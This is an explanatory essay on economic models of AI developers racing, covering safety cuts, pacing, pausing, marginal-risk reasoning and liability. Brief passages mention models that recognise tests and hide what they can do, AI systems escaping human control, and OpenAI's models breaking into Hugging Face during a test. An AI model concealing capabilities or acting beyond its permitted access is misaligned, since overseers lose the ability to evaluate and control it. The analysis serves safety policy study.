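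With public information, the leader knows exactly how safe it can be without inviting a challenge. If it chooses safety *s*, the runner-up must make up the gap *D* to win, so it has to set its own safety just below *s* − *D*. Its payoff is then about *s* − *D*, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. The runner-up stays out as long as *s* − *D* is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *es* is no more than *D*. The leader wants as much safety as possible within that limit, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or full safety if the gap is larger than *e*.

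When µ is 2, the gap between two teams is at least 1 a quarter of the time, and the leader is then completely safe. In the other three quarters of cases, the leader cuts its safety and the chance of disaster averages 56 percent, so the overall chance of disaster is 42 percent.

The leader's safety depends on the gap and the enmity as follows.

| Gap *D* | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
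| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At an exact tie, safety is zero for any enmity above zero, and disaster is certain. Suppose two tied teams with enmity 0.1 both choose a safety of 0.9. Each has an even chance of a payoff of 0.9 as the winner or 0.81 as the loser, so it expects 0.855. If one drops its safety to 0.89, it wins for certain and expects 0.89. The other can then drop to 0.88, and so on until both reach zero. Each ends with a payoff of 0, but could have expected 0.95 if both had stayed completely safe.

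This result depends on a tied team being able to win with any cut in safety, however small. If a team had to give up 0.1 of its safety to be sure of winning, a team with enmity 0.1 would lower its expected payoff from 0.95 to 0.90 by leaving full safety, so it would stay there. With enmity 1, the same cut would raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.9, and the undercutting would continue until safety fell to 0.2. The prediction for tied teams is therefore much more robust when they strongly mind losing to each other than when they hardly mind.

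More competitors make a close race more likely. With five teams and the other settings unchanged, the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent with no information and about 67 percent with private or public information. The average gap between the best team and the runner-up falls from 0.67 to 0.33. This matters for a shared loss among four or five companies because the leader has to worry about whichever rival is closest.

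The model does not represent the loss of the inability argument. Each team chooses its level of safety based on its rivals, whether or not anyone has crossed a capability threshold. Two companies that have both crossed a threshold but are far apart in capability would fall in the top rows of the table, where the leader can be careful without losing its lead. The model supports the case for racing only when companies that lose the argument together are also close in capability, or believe that they are.

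### What the model leaves out

In the model, teams choose their safety levels once, all at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others. But teams that can respond to each other's cuts can also respond to each other's pauses, and the model doesn't let a team stop in public, wait to see whether its rivals follow, and start again if they don't. Restraint was possible in the two-developer stag hunt because a developer could pause first, so leaving out that option favours racing. In newer models with a shared hazard, firms can react to each other over time, and racing is no longer the only possible result.

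The model also has a finishing line, after which one team has won. Articles from Lawfare and the Asia Society both deny that AI has one, and the Asia Society's article notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. If a winner's advantage wears off, a rival's success does the losers less harm, which amounts to lower enmity in the model, and a company that expects to catch up later has much less reason to take risks now. For example, a team with a gap of 0.05 would choose a safety of 0.5 at enmity 0.1, compared with 0.05 at enmity 1.

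Precautions may also slow developers less than they do in the model. Businesses want AI that does what they ask, so some safety work should help a developer sell its AI. Safety work that doesn't slow a developer wouldn't give a rival any opening, and a leader could do it even in a tie. The problem is work that only delays a launch, such as testing a safeguard for another two months.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes other research that points towards racing without relying on such precise calculations. In models by Han and colleagues, firms learn from one another's success and often ignore safety norms unless policy gives them a reason not to. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield compared AI with several other industries and identified legal and economic incentives that may encourage firms to cut corners. They expected existing competition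 law to be too weak to prevent this by itself.

Armstrong and colleagues found the no-information condition safest, but warned that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach an agreement. Private information is also not always safer than public information. With two teams, enmity 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent with private information and 67 percent with public. When µ and *e* are both low, a leader that can see it is safely ahead takes more care than one that has to guess.

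They also suggested that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging their projects or agreeing on common aims. Teams that coordinated in this way could also agree to move away from the equilibrium when the race was especially dangerous. The model doesn't include such agreements, so we can't use it to judge how likely they are to work.

Bova and colleagues extended the model with a *windfall clause*, under which firms commit to donating much of any extremely large profits to good causes. The winner and the losers value the donations equally, so the firms have less to compete for, which has the same effect as lower enmity. With enmity 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 without the clause. If firms regard a donation as half as bad as a disaster, a pledge of 89 percent of the profits is enough to make the leader completely safe. The leader's expected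 payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.56, even though it gives most of the money away, because a disaster was so likely without the pledge.

Bova and colleagues find that firms are more willing to join a clause of this kind when the competition is more dangerous. A close race therefore gives companies more reason both to cut safety and to make a deal that prevents it. But when companies are exactly tied, even a pledge of 99 percent is not enough, because it leaves a little enmity, which in the model pushes safety to zero. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

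### When a rival's model can already do it

A company that can no longer call its model harmless may still argue that releasing it adds little harm if attackers can already use a rival's model. Some developers' policies now allow for this marginal-risk reasoning when a rival has gone ahead with a release. If all developers lose the inability argument at once, they can all turn to this reasoning.

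The argument that one developer's restraint does little good has some force for misuse. Suppose one widely available model creates a 10 percent chance of a serious attack within a year, and a second, equally capable model raises that to only 11 percent because most attackers need just one. The second developer would give up a great deal of revenue for a small gain in safety by withholding its model.

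Marginal-risk reasoning holds only if the rival has already released its model, though. If two companies have each lost the inability argument and neither has launched, each may expect the other to go ahead and so count its own launch as adding only one point. Both then launch, and together they add all 11. Each predicted the other correctly, but only because the other reasoned the same way. If either could trust the other to wait, it would see that its own launch added ten points. Before either has launched, the reasoning is mainly a reason to expect racing rather than to think it harmless.

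Rivals' safeguards matter as much as their models' capabilities, because attackers will look for whichever capable model is easiest to misuse. A developer that releases a poorly protected model into a market of well-protected ones may add most of the danger, even if its rivals' models are just as capable. Marginal-risk reasoning can at most justify matching the least protected model on the market, and if every developer does that, all their safeguards will be as weak as those of the most careless company.

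An additional supplier adds risk even when its safeguards match those of existing suppliers. Martin mentions a report from Anthropic about users in unnamed countries who tried to use its model Claude for research that could help them build biological weapons. If Anthropic blocks such users, each additional company with a comparable model gives them another chance. Developers could reduce this risk by telling one another whom they have blocked.

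The reasoning is strongest once a comparable open-weight model is available, because anybody can run that model privately and remove its safeguards. If the gap of about four months in the Mozilla figures held for the dangerous skill, a developer that withheld its model could expect to delay misuse by only about that long. The delay could still be useful, because software companies could find and fix flaws in their products before attackers had the same help.

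Marginal-risk reasoning is much weaker if the danger is that a system itself goes out of control. Suppose that two companies each run a system with an independent 5 percent chance of escaping human control and causing a catastrophe. Together they create a 9.75 percent risk, so the second company adds 4.75 points, almost as much as the first. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it made no difference that other companies also had capable models, because the break-in came from OpenAI's own test.

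*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, instead assumes that a rival that merely catches up adds no danger. This assumption fits dangers that any one capable model creates in full, such as misuse by attackers who need only one model. It fits loss of control only if the two systems would fail together, which might happen if the companies train their models in similar ways and both end up with the same hidden flaw. The second company would then add less than 4.75 points by going ahead, but only because it already expected its rival's system to fail in the same circumstances as its own.

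## Whether a tied developer gains by racing when disaster would hit everyone

Fear of a shared disaster gives even a company that cares only about profit a reason to be careful. How strong that reason is determines whether tied developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, where trust could be enough to hold them both back.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong essay by someone who teaches philosophy, sets out the payoffs that a prisoner's dilemma requires and argues that the AI race does not have them, though many commentators assume it does. Readers can move sliders to enter their own estimates, including the probability of doom. Economists have made the same comparison in more detail, and their results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about what a rival does next.

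### A race against a rising safety threshold

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assumed that a firm could never restart after stopping. In their *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can each set their speed anywhere from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past development.

The safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, which is more than 0 and less than 1. Firms that develop at full speed therefore always end up above it, while a firm on the threshold can stay there by developing at speed *g*, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Disaster can strike only above the threshold, and the hazard may grow with the distance above it. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard immediately, because the existing model remains too capable for current safety work until the threshold catches up.

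Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β, so both firms gain if they advance equally. Suppose α is 30 percent for a year of full-speed development, β is 20 percent, and safety advances at half of full speed, so a firm that keeps pace with safety develops at half speed. If both firms race, their profits grow 10 percent a year. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow 5 percent a year and they face no danger.

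Suppose firms discount future profits at 25 percent a year and face a constant hazard above the threshold. The hazard lowers the value of future profits exactly as an equal increase in the discount rate would, so profits that start at 1 a year and grow at a rate *x* are worth 1/(0.25 − *x* + hazard). Joint pacing, with 5 percent growth and no hazard, is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.05), or 5. Joint racing, with 10 percent growth and a hazard of 8 percent a year, is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.10 + 0.08), or about 4.3. The two are equal at a hazard of 5 percent, which is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. At higher hazards, both firms prefer joint pacing.

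### Why preferring to pace together is not enough

Suppose each firm had to choose one speed permanently, without seeing the other's choice. The same formula gives one firm's payoff for each combination of speeds when the two start tied on the safety threshold.

| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Races while rival paces | Paces while rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 5.0 | 5.6 | 12.5 | 3.0 |
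| 8 percent | 5.0 | 4.3 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| 20 percent | 5.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

At 3 percent, each firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, and both do better if both race than if both pace. At 8 percent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 5 if both pace and 4.3 if both race, but racing is still the better choice for each firm. If its rival paces, a firm gets 7.7 by racing instead of 5, and if its rival races, it gets 4.3 by racing instead of 2.6. At 20 percent, a firm that races against a pacing rival gets 4 instead of 5, so they are in a stag hunt. The dilemma becomes a stag hunt at 15 percent.

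Fudenberg and Koh's firms see each other's moves immediately, which gives them a way out of the dilemma. Each firm can pace as long as the other has always paced, and race forever if the other ever stops pacing. A firm that breaks away then faces a racing rival at once, so it gets 4.3 instead of 7.7, less than the 5 it gets by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms tied on the threshold can sustain permanent pacing this way if and only if they prefer it to joint racing, provided the hazard is low enough for the threat to race to be credible. That preference is enough only because each firm can respond to the other's moves. If its rival noticed late, a firm that broke away would get some of the 7.7 in the meantime.

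Pacing may not be the only equilibrium even when developers respond to each other immediately. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions for firms that choose their speeds based on their current positions.

| Hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 5 percent | Racing, but never permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5 to 15 percent | Both racing and pacing |
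| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 15 percent | Pacing, but not always racing |

The cutoffs are the profit growth that firms give up by slowing from full speed to *g*. Two firms that slow together give up 5 percent a year, because each benefits from the other's slowdown, while a firm that slows alone gives up 15 percent. Where the danger grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same, and compare that with the cutoffs.

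The upper cutoff depends on what a leader can do. A firm that is on the threshold and slightly ahead can slow down and keep both firms out of danger until its rival catches up. Once the hazard exceeds 15 percent, that safe interval is worth more to the leader than the lead it would lose, so it would slow down even against a rival that never does, and racing in every position is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that is exactly level faces the same danger but can't create a safe interval alone, because its rival would pass the threshold without it.

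In the middle region, firms that expect each other to race will race, even though both would prefer to pace. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader on the threshold whose rival always races. The leader's payoff is 0.3396 times its initial rate of profit if it slows down until the rival draws level and then resumes racing, and 0.3448 times if it races from the start. Slowing down reduces its payoff by only 1.5 percent, but the leader has no reason to do it unless it thinks the rival might slow down too.

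Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because firms give up less speed by pacing. If safety research in the example advanced at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50, firms would prefer joint pacing above a hazard of 2 percent, and always racing would stop being an equilibrium above 6 percent.

### Noticing the loss early or late

In the pacing equilibrium, tied firms race below the safety threshold, because there is no danger yet, and develop at speed *g* when they are on it. If they have overshot it by a little, both pause until safety catches up, but if they have overshot it by a lot, both race.

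A long pause is unattractive because profits do not grow while the hazard continues. In the example with a hazard of 8 percent, a six-month pause followed by pacing is worth 4.7 and a two-year pause about 4.1, compared with 4.3 for racing. The firms are indifferent between pausing and racing when the pause lasts about 15 months. The longest pause they would accept is less than six months at a hazard of 6 percent, about 22 months at 10 percent, and nearly three years at 15 percent.

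In the example, safety advances at half of full speed, so it needs as long to catch up as the firms spent racing past the threshold. Two firms will therefore pause if they discover their mistake after six months, but keep racing if they discover it after two years. By then, both firms do better if they both race than if they both pause, so a binding contract between them wouldn't help. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' profits, and the public might well prefer a pause even after two years.

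Developers therefore benefit from learning early that the inability argument no longer holds. A developer that gives up the argument once it cannot rule out dangerous capabilities will stop sooner than one that waits for proof of them, so it will have less safety work to catch up on. If models can recognise tests and hide what they can do, two developers could go far past the safety threshold before either suspects it. They would lose the argument at the same time, but too late for the pacing equilibrium to restrain them.

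A developer that loses its inability argument is still below the safety threshold if its safeguards are good enough to cover the new capability. In this equilibrium, two tied developers would continue at full speed until they reached the threshold. Treating the shared loss as a natural stopping point assumes either that safeguards aren't ready or that developers will stop before the danger starts.

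Two tied firms can pause immediately because neither has to wait for the other. A leader that is already above the threshold sometimes does best to race a little further before waiting for its rival, and if safety is far enough behind, it never pauses.

### When the shared disaster cancels out

Tan (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about shared disasters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two players who choose when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most cognitive tasks, and assumes that the first to deploy takes nearly everything.

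Suppose a rival is certain to deploy next month, and deployment has a 50 percent chance of causing disaster no matter who does it. If all goes well, the first to deploy gets 100 and the other gets 0. In a disaster, each loses 1,000. A developer that deploys first expects 50 − 500, or −450, while one that waits expects 0 − 500, or −500. If each would lose 10,000 instead, the two figures would be −4,950 and −5,000. Deploying first is better by 50 however large the loss, because the expected loss from disaster is the same either way.

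Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss the *suicide region*. It grows as ruin becomes worse, because the prize needed to make deployment worthwhile rises while the players' incentive to deploy first stays the same. Tan also expects smaller disasters to do little to deter players, since the winner would still take nearly everything.

The cancellation depends on the rival going ahead regardless. If waiting led the rival to wait too, the developer in the example would compare −450 with 0, and a costlier disaster would make waiting more attractive. That is why Fudenberg and Koh's firms can hold back. The cancellation also requires that the second system add no danger, which would not hold if the two systems could fail independently.

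Tan acknowledges the contrast with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. In their model, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game in which joint restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. According to Tan, the models differ because the report's players can still choose whether to start a race, while his are already in one and take the other's acceleration for granted. Developers that lose the inability argument together could be in either position, because they have been racing for years but the loss gives them a new occasion to ask what the others will do.

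A similar logic applies to larger groups of firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. They find that firms expect to gain from AGI in markets below a critical size, but in larger markets they expect to lose from it and race anyway. In an article from her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda said these firms race "because other firms are racing." A firm that stayed out would suffer the catastrophe too, so it may as well race and hope to win.

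### How much faster three labs go

The economist Li Gan models such a race numerically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three labs go through a takeoff period, which begins with a model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research, chooses what share to use for capability research, and serves customers with the rest. When the labs race, each uses 50 percent for capability research and the period lasts 18 months. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they use 0.06 percent and the period lasts 69 months.

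Gan explains the difference by asking how much danger an extra month must remove before a lab accepts the delay. Under the common rule, a month is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard of the takeoff by 0.25 percent, which is the cost of receiving profits a month later. A racing lab wants a reduction of 8.3 percent. It has two additional reasons to hurry:

- Labs compete for a prize, commercial leadership. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning it, compared with a third if all three are level.
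- A lab counts only its own loss from a catastrophe and ignores what the other two would lose. Gan calls this the *hazard externality*.

The effects of the two reasons multiply. A lab that competed for the prize but counted everyone's losses would want a reduction of 2.75 percent. Because the lab actually ignores two thirds of the losses, it wants three times that, about 8.3 percent. Without the prize, ignoring those losses would raise the reduction it wants from 0.25 percent to only 0.75 percent.

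It is therefore hard to say how much of the danger comes from the race. Gan starts with the main case, in which racing labs face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and removes each reason in turn.

| | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Labs race | 75 percent |
| No contest, but each lab ignores the others' losses | 12 percent |
| Contest, but each lab counts everyone's losses | 33 percent |
| Common rule | 6 percent |

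If Gan removes the contest first, 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule closes. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the contest accounts for only the remaining 39 percent. The contest's average share is 65 percent. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, these figures are 69, 20 and 44 percent, so the hazard externality explains slightly more than half of the gap on average. Even if nobody could win anything by arriving first, a shared fear of disaster would slow the race a great deal but would not stop it by itself.

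One lab's restraint achieves far less than a common rule. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 percent to 35, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57. That is 27 percent of the reduction under the common rule. Most of it comes from the restrained lab's own systems, which account for a third of the hazard when all three race. Even if its rivals didn't slow down, the chance would fall to about 61 percent. One lab's restraint does more good here than a tied firm's does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a rival that keeps racing creates all the danger.

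Safety research lowers the risk less than it could, because racing labs use some of the extra safety to go faster. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, racing labs would raise their capability research from 50 percent to 75, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety controls but not speed, to leave the race just as fast. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms can agree to advance capabilities no faster than safety and punish any firm that breaks the agreement.

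Each of Gan's labs chooses one research share for the whole period, so none can threaten to speed up if another does. They may race more because of this restriction than because of the level of danger. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months corresponds to an average hazard of about 92 percent a year, and a 25 percent chance to about 19 percent. Both are above the 15 percent at which always racing stopped being an equilibrium in the two-firm example. Firms that could respond to each other might pace at such hazards, unless development raised their profits much faster than 30 percent a year, as it could in a race to automate science.

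The model's inputs are assumptions, and some of them determine its results. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the 50 percent research share and adjusts the strength of the contest until racing labs choose it. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race that fast, but it can't confirm that they do. No contest is strong enough to produce the 50 percent share if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are below 11.8 percent, although Gan argues that the chance given a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate.

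If every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would voluntarily slow to the common pace. No lab could get ahead, so they would have no contest to win. Each lab's research would also advance everyone's models, so a lab that sped up would face all of the extra hazard. Developers that lose the inability argument together are tied at that moment, but without immediate publication each can still hope to pull ahead. Gan notes that publication would fall short of this in practice, because labs would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read the findings too.

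### When more companies are tied

When a catastrophe would hurt every company, it is more likely with five companies than with two. In Gan's main case, two labs use 11 percent of their computing power for capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. With three labs, the chance is 75 percent. With four or five, each lab uses the maximum of 95 percent, and the chance rises to 81 percent.

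These figures assume that adding a lab doesn't raise total hazard at a given pace, so the increase comes entirely from how the labs behave. Gan also considers the case where each lab adds its own fixed amount of hazard. An additional lab can then make the others spend less on capability research, but total risk still rises for every number of labs from one to five.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and dividing it among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed. Adding labs has an effect in the same direction in Gan's model, although there each additional lab has its own computing power. Both results are reasons to care how many companies have lost the inability argument, even if all of them are equally alarmed.

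They agree less about leading by example. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is large enough compared with what each lab keeps whether or not it wins; otherwise they speed up. Any prize is enough with two labs, but it must be more than three times what each lab keeps with three labs, and more than eight times with four. A company thinking of slowing down first therefore needs to know how many others are level with it and what they stand to win.

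### Who bears the disaster

In all the models so far, a disaster harms every firm. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, mainly study the opposite case, in which a firm that ignores safety bears the setback alone. Firms in their model go through several rounds of development to win a market. A careless firm saves the cost of precautions and works faster, but it may lose everything it has earned. Firms tend to copy whichever behaviour earns the most.

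In a short race, the final prize matters far more than income along the way. If careless firms work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, two careless firms share the prize sooner, so they do better than two careful ones unless the chance of a setback exceeds 33 percent. Above that, both would be better off careful, but carelessness still spreads until the chance exceeds 78 percent, because a careless firm takes the whole prize from a careful one.

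The 78 percent figure assumes a firm is equally likely to face a careful or a careless rival. A careful firm gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one, for an average of 0.25. A careless firm gets the whole prize or half of it, for an average of 0.75, and its speed makes this worth 1.5 times as much per round, or 1.125. The two choices are worth the same when the careless firm has a 22 percent chance of keeping its gains, and so a 78 percent chance of a setback. With five firms, the chance of a setback has to exceed 94 percent before being careful is worth more, because a careful firm is more likely to face at least one careless rival.

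Making a reckless company bear the losses from its own disaster is not enough to end a close race if the prize is large. Han and colleagues also test what happens when the careful firm loses its earnings in its rival's disaster. In a short race, this changes little, since a careful firm that has lost to a careless one has almost no earnings to lose. In a very long race, where firms depend mainly on income from each round, it makes carelessness more common, because being careful no longer protects a firm from its rival's disaster. With the settings they use most often and no chance of carelessness being detected, firms that are always careful do better than careless ones only if the chance of a setback exceeds 64 percent when the careless firm suffers alone, and 74 percent when both suffer.

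Sharing the disaster can therefore encourage restraint or discourage it, depending on what a firm achieves by holding back.

| Model | Who bears the disaster | What one firm achieves by holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both firms | Safety if its rival follows, but none at a tie if its rival races on |
| Tan | Both players | None, because its rival deploys anyway |
| Gan | Every lab | Just over a quarter of what a common rule achieves |
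| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Every firm | A slower race, if rivals believe its commitment |
| Han and colleagues, main version | Only the careless firm | It escapes the setback but may lose the prize |
| Han and colleagues, shared version | Both firms | It can still lose its earnings when a careless rival has a disaster |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms benefit when a disaster would hit them both, because each knows that the other fears it and can respond. Han and colleagues include firms that start out careful and then copy their rival's previous move, but even these don't stop carelessness from spreading in a short race. A careless rival can take the prize by gaining a dominant lead once, so responding in the next round does little to punish it.

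Companies would count only part of the danger from an attack that left most of them in business. Suppose the chance of a serious attack above the safety threshold is 8 percent a year, but only one attack in four would end the developers' profits. Two profit-seeking firms would then act on a hazard of 2 percent. In the earlier example, that moves them from the region where pacing is possible to the one where they only race, although the public still faces a hazard of 8 percent.

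Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they counted some of the losses to society. Liability is one way to make them do so, and Tan calculates that a large enough private liability would close the suicide region. He concedes that nobody could collect after an existential disaster, but he expects the prospect of paying to deter careless deployment beforehand. Collecting would be less of a problem after an attack that mainly harmed the public, because the courts would still be working and the company would still have money.

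## Whether knowing more about rivals slows or speeds the race

Developers that lose the inability argument together will want to know what the others are doing, and governments or outside evaluators could help them find out. Whether this information favours restraint depends on what they learn. A developer that learns its rival's model is as good as its own may cut its precautions to get ahead, but one that learns its rival has stopped may decide to stop too. A company can reveal either fact without the other, by announcing a pause while keeping its test results private, or by publishing the results and continuing development.

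### Learning how capable a rival is

In the 2013 model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, disaster is usually most likely when all the teams know how capable the others are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach a more mixed conclusion about states racing to deploy a powerful military technology. As in the 2013 model, precautions slow a state down and a disaster harms everyone. Revealing capabilities leads states to compete less if they turn out to be far apart in capability, but harder if they turn out to be close.

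In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, the leader also takes more care when it can see a large gap, so both models make a visible gap safer than a visible tie. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the developer with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues vary how much a small lead raises the chance of winning, and find that races are usually more dangerous when it raises the chance more.

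Tied teams in the 2013 model undercut each other because the smallest cut in safety makes victory certain. Suppose instead that cutting safety from 0.9 to 0.89 raises a team's chance of victory only from 50 to 50.5 percent, and that the team gains nothing if the other wins. The cut lowers its expected payoff from 0.45 to 0.449, so neither team makes the cut. Tied AI companies are therefore less likely to undercut each other if customers barely notice a small difference between their models.

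In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues add that public knowledge can stop a competitor from wrongly believing it is behind and starting a dangerous race. A company that hears rumours about a rival's unreleased model could easily make this mistake. The rival's announcement that it had lost the inability argument wouldn't show how capable the model was. Test scores would, but if they showed a tie, the companies might race harder. Scores alone also wouldn't show whether the rival was still developing.

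### Why firms stop when they can see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when firms learn about each other's decisions to stop. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on the most advanced technology and disappears once both firms have stopped. It is as if disaster strikes when the technology crosses some unknown level, so a firm that stops short of that level is safe.

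For example, a year of a firm's own progress might raise its profits by 20 percent, and a year of its rival's progress might lower them by 10 percent. The hazard starts at zero and rises by 2 percentage points each year, reaching 10 percent a year at year 5 and 20 percent at year 10.

A firm that considers developing for another month compares what it would gain with what it would risk. The month raises all its later profits at a rate of 20 percent a year and puts all of them at risk at the current hazard. Both rates apply to the same future profits, so it doesn't matter how heavily the firm discounts the future. If it can see its rival stop, neither firm goes past year 10, for the following reasons:

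1. If the rival has already stopped, the remaining firm gains by continuing until year 10 and loses by continuing after that. At year 10 or later, it stops immediately.
2. If both firms are still developing at year 10, either can end the danger by stopping. Its rival will see the stop and become the remaining firm, so the rival will stop too, with the firms still level.
3. If a firm carries on past year 10, the best it can hope for is that its rival stays where it is. Carrying on is a loss even then. If the rival advances too, the firm does worse still, because its profits suffer and the danger may last longer.

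Stopping at year 10 is therefore better than continuing, whatever a firm expects its rival to do. Each firm needs only to expect that its rival will notice the stop and then act in its own interest. The firms don't need an agreement or a belief that the other is cautious by nature. The argument also works for more than two firms. With four, the last would stop, so the third can stop knowing that the last will follow, and so on back to the first.

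But both firms would do better if they stopped at year 5. When they advance together, each firm's profits grow by only 10 percent a year, because the rival's progress cancels half of the gain. The hazard reaches 10 percent a year at year 5, so continuing together after that leaves both worse off. But if only one firm stops at year 5, the other can still raise its profits by 20 percent a year at a hazard of 10 percent, so it continues alone until year 10. In this example, both firms stop at year 10 in every equilibrium.

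| | Both stop at year 5 | Both stop at year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that disaster has struck | 22 percent | 63 percent |
| Each firm's profits if it hasn't, compared with the start | 1.65 times | 2.72 times |
| Expected profits, allowing for disaster | 1.28 times | 1.00 times |

The hazard averages 5 percent a year over the first five years, for a total of 0.25, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.25), or 78 percent. Over ten years it averages 10 percent a year, for a total of 1, so the chance of survival is e^(−1), or 37 percent. By year 10, each firm's expected profits have fallen back to their starting level. The firms earned more in the meantime, but the last five years of racing erased the lasting gain from the first five. In this example, perfect information about stopping prevents an endless race but still leaves a 63 percent chance of disaster.

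Firms can also go further when they are tied. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms divide a market according to their capabilities, so a firm with half of the market has more left to win than one with 90 percent. Suppose a year of progress raises a firm's profits by 10 percent plus a fifth of its rival's market share. A tied firm then gains 20 percent, and a leader with 90 percent of the market gains 12 percent. If its rival stopped, the tied firm would continue until the hazard exceeded 20 percent a year, while the leader would stop once it exceeded 12 percent.

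### When stopping is temporary or the danger remains

Fudenberg and Koh note that the year-10 ceiling no longer holds if firms can restart, as real developers can, because threats to resume could sustain a race beyond it. The same threats could instead help firms stop earlier. A firm might stay stopped at year 5 if it knew that its rival would respond to any restart by resuming immediately.

The ceiling also depends on the assumption that stopping ends the danger. That fits the fear that one more advance will produce a system nobody can control. It doesn't fit the misuse of models that customers already have, since attackers can keep using them after development stops. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a hazard that stays at its highest level after both firms have stopped. A firm then cares about how much danger the next advance would add, not how much already exists.

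In the example, a firm at year 10 would face a hazard of 20 percent a year even if it stopped. Another year of progress would raise the hazard to 22 percent. If the firm discounts profits at 5 percent a year, the extra hazard lowers the value of its future profits by about 7 percent, but the progress raises its profits by 20 percent, so it continues. Fudenberg and Koh describe this as having "nothing left to lose". Two developers that had already released dangerous models could react to their shared loss in the same way, even if each could see everything the other did.

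### When news of a stop arrives late

A firm that stops first is worse off until its rival notices, because the rival's continued development reduces the firm's profits and prolongs the risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain, though there are still equilibria in which they stop.

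We can calculate how long that is by assuming the same effects on profits, a constant hazard of 25 percent a year and a discount rate of 15 percent. The payoffs below are multiples of a firm's current yearly profits.

| What the firm does | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Races forever, as does its rival | 3.3 |
| Stops, and its rival never notices | 2.0 |
| Stops, and its rival notices after five years on average | 3.3 |
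| Stops, and its rival notices after one year on average | 5.1 |
| Stops, and its rival stops immediately | 6.7 |

Racing forever is an equilibrium only if news that a rival has stopped takes more than five years on average to arrive. For a more impatient firm, with a discount rate of 50 percent, the threshold is 18 months. Rivals would probably notice well before then if an AI company openly stopped training new models. At hazards this high, slow news is therefore a weak reason to expect endless racing between firms that trust each other to respond.

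Delay in learning that a rival has stopped still makes the race longer. Each firm would prefer to stop second, because it can build a small lead before it learns that the other has stopped. Both may therefore race past the point at which they would have stopped with perfect information. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under some further conditions, the expected extra racing shrinks towards zero as firms learn of each other's stops faster. A firm has little reason to hold out for a lead of a few weeks when every extra month of joint racing harms it much more than the lead would help.

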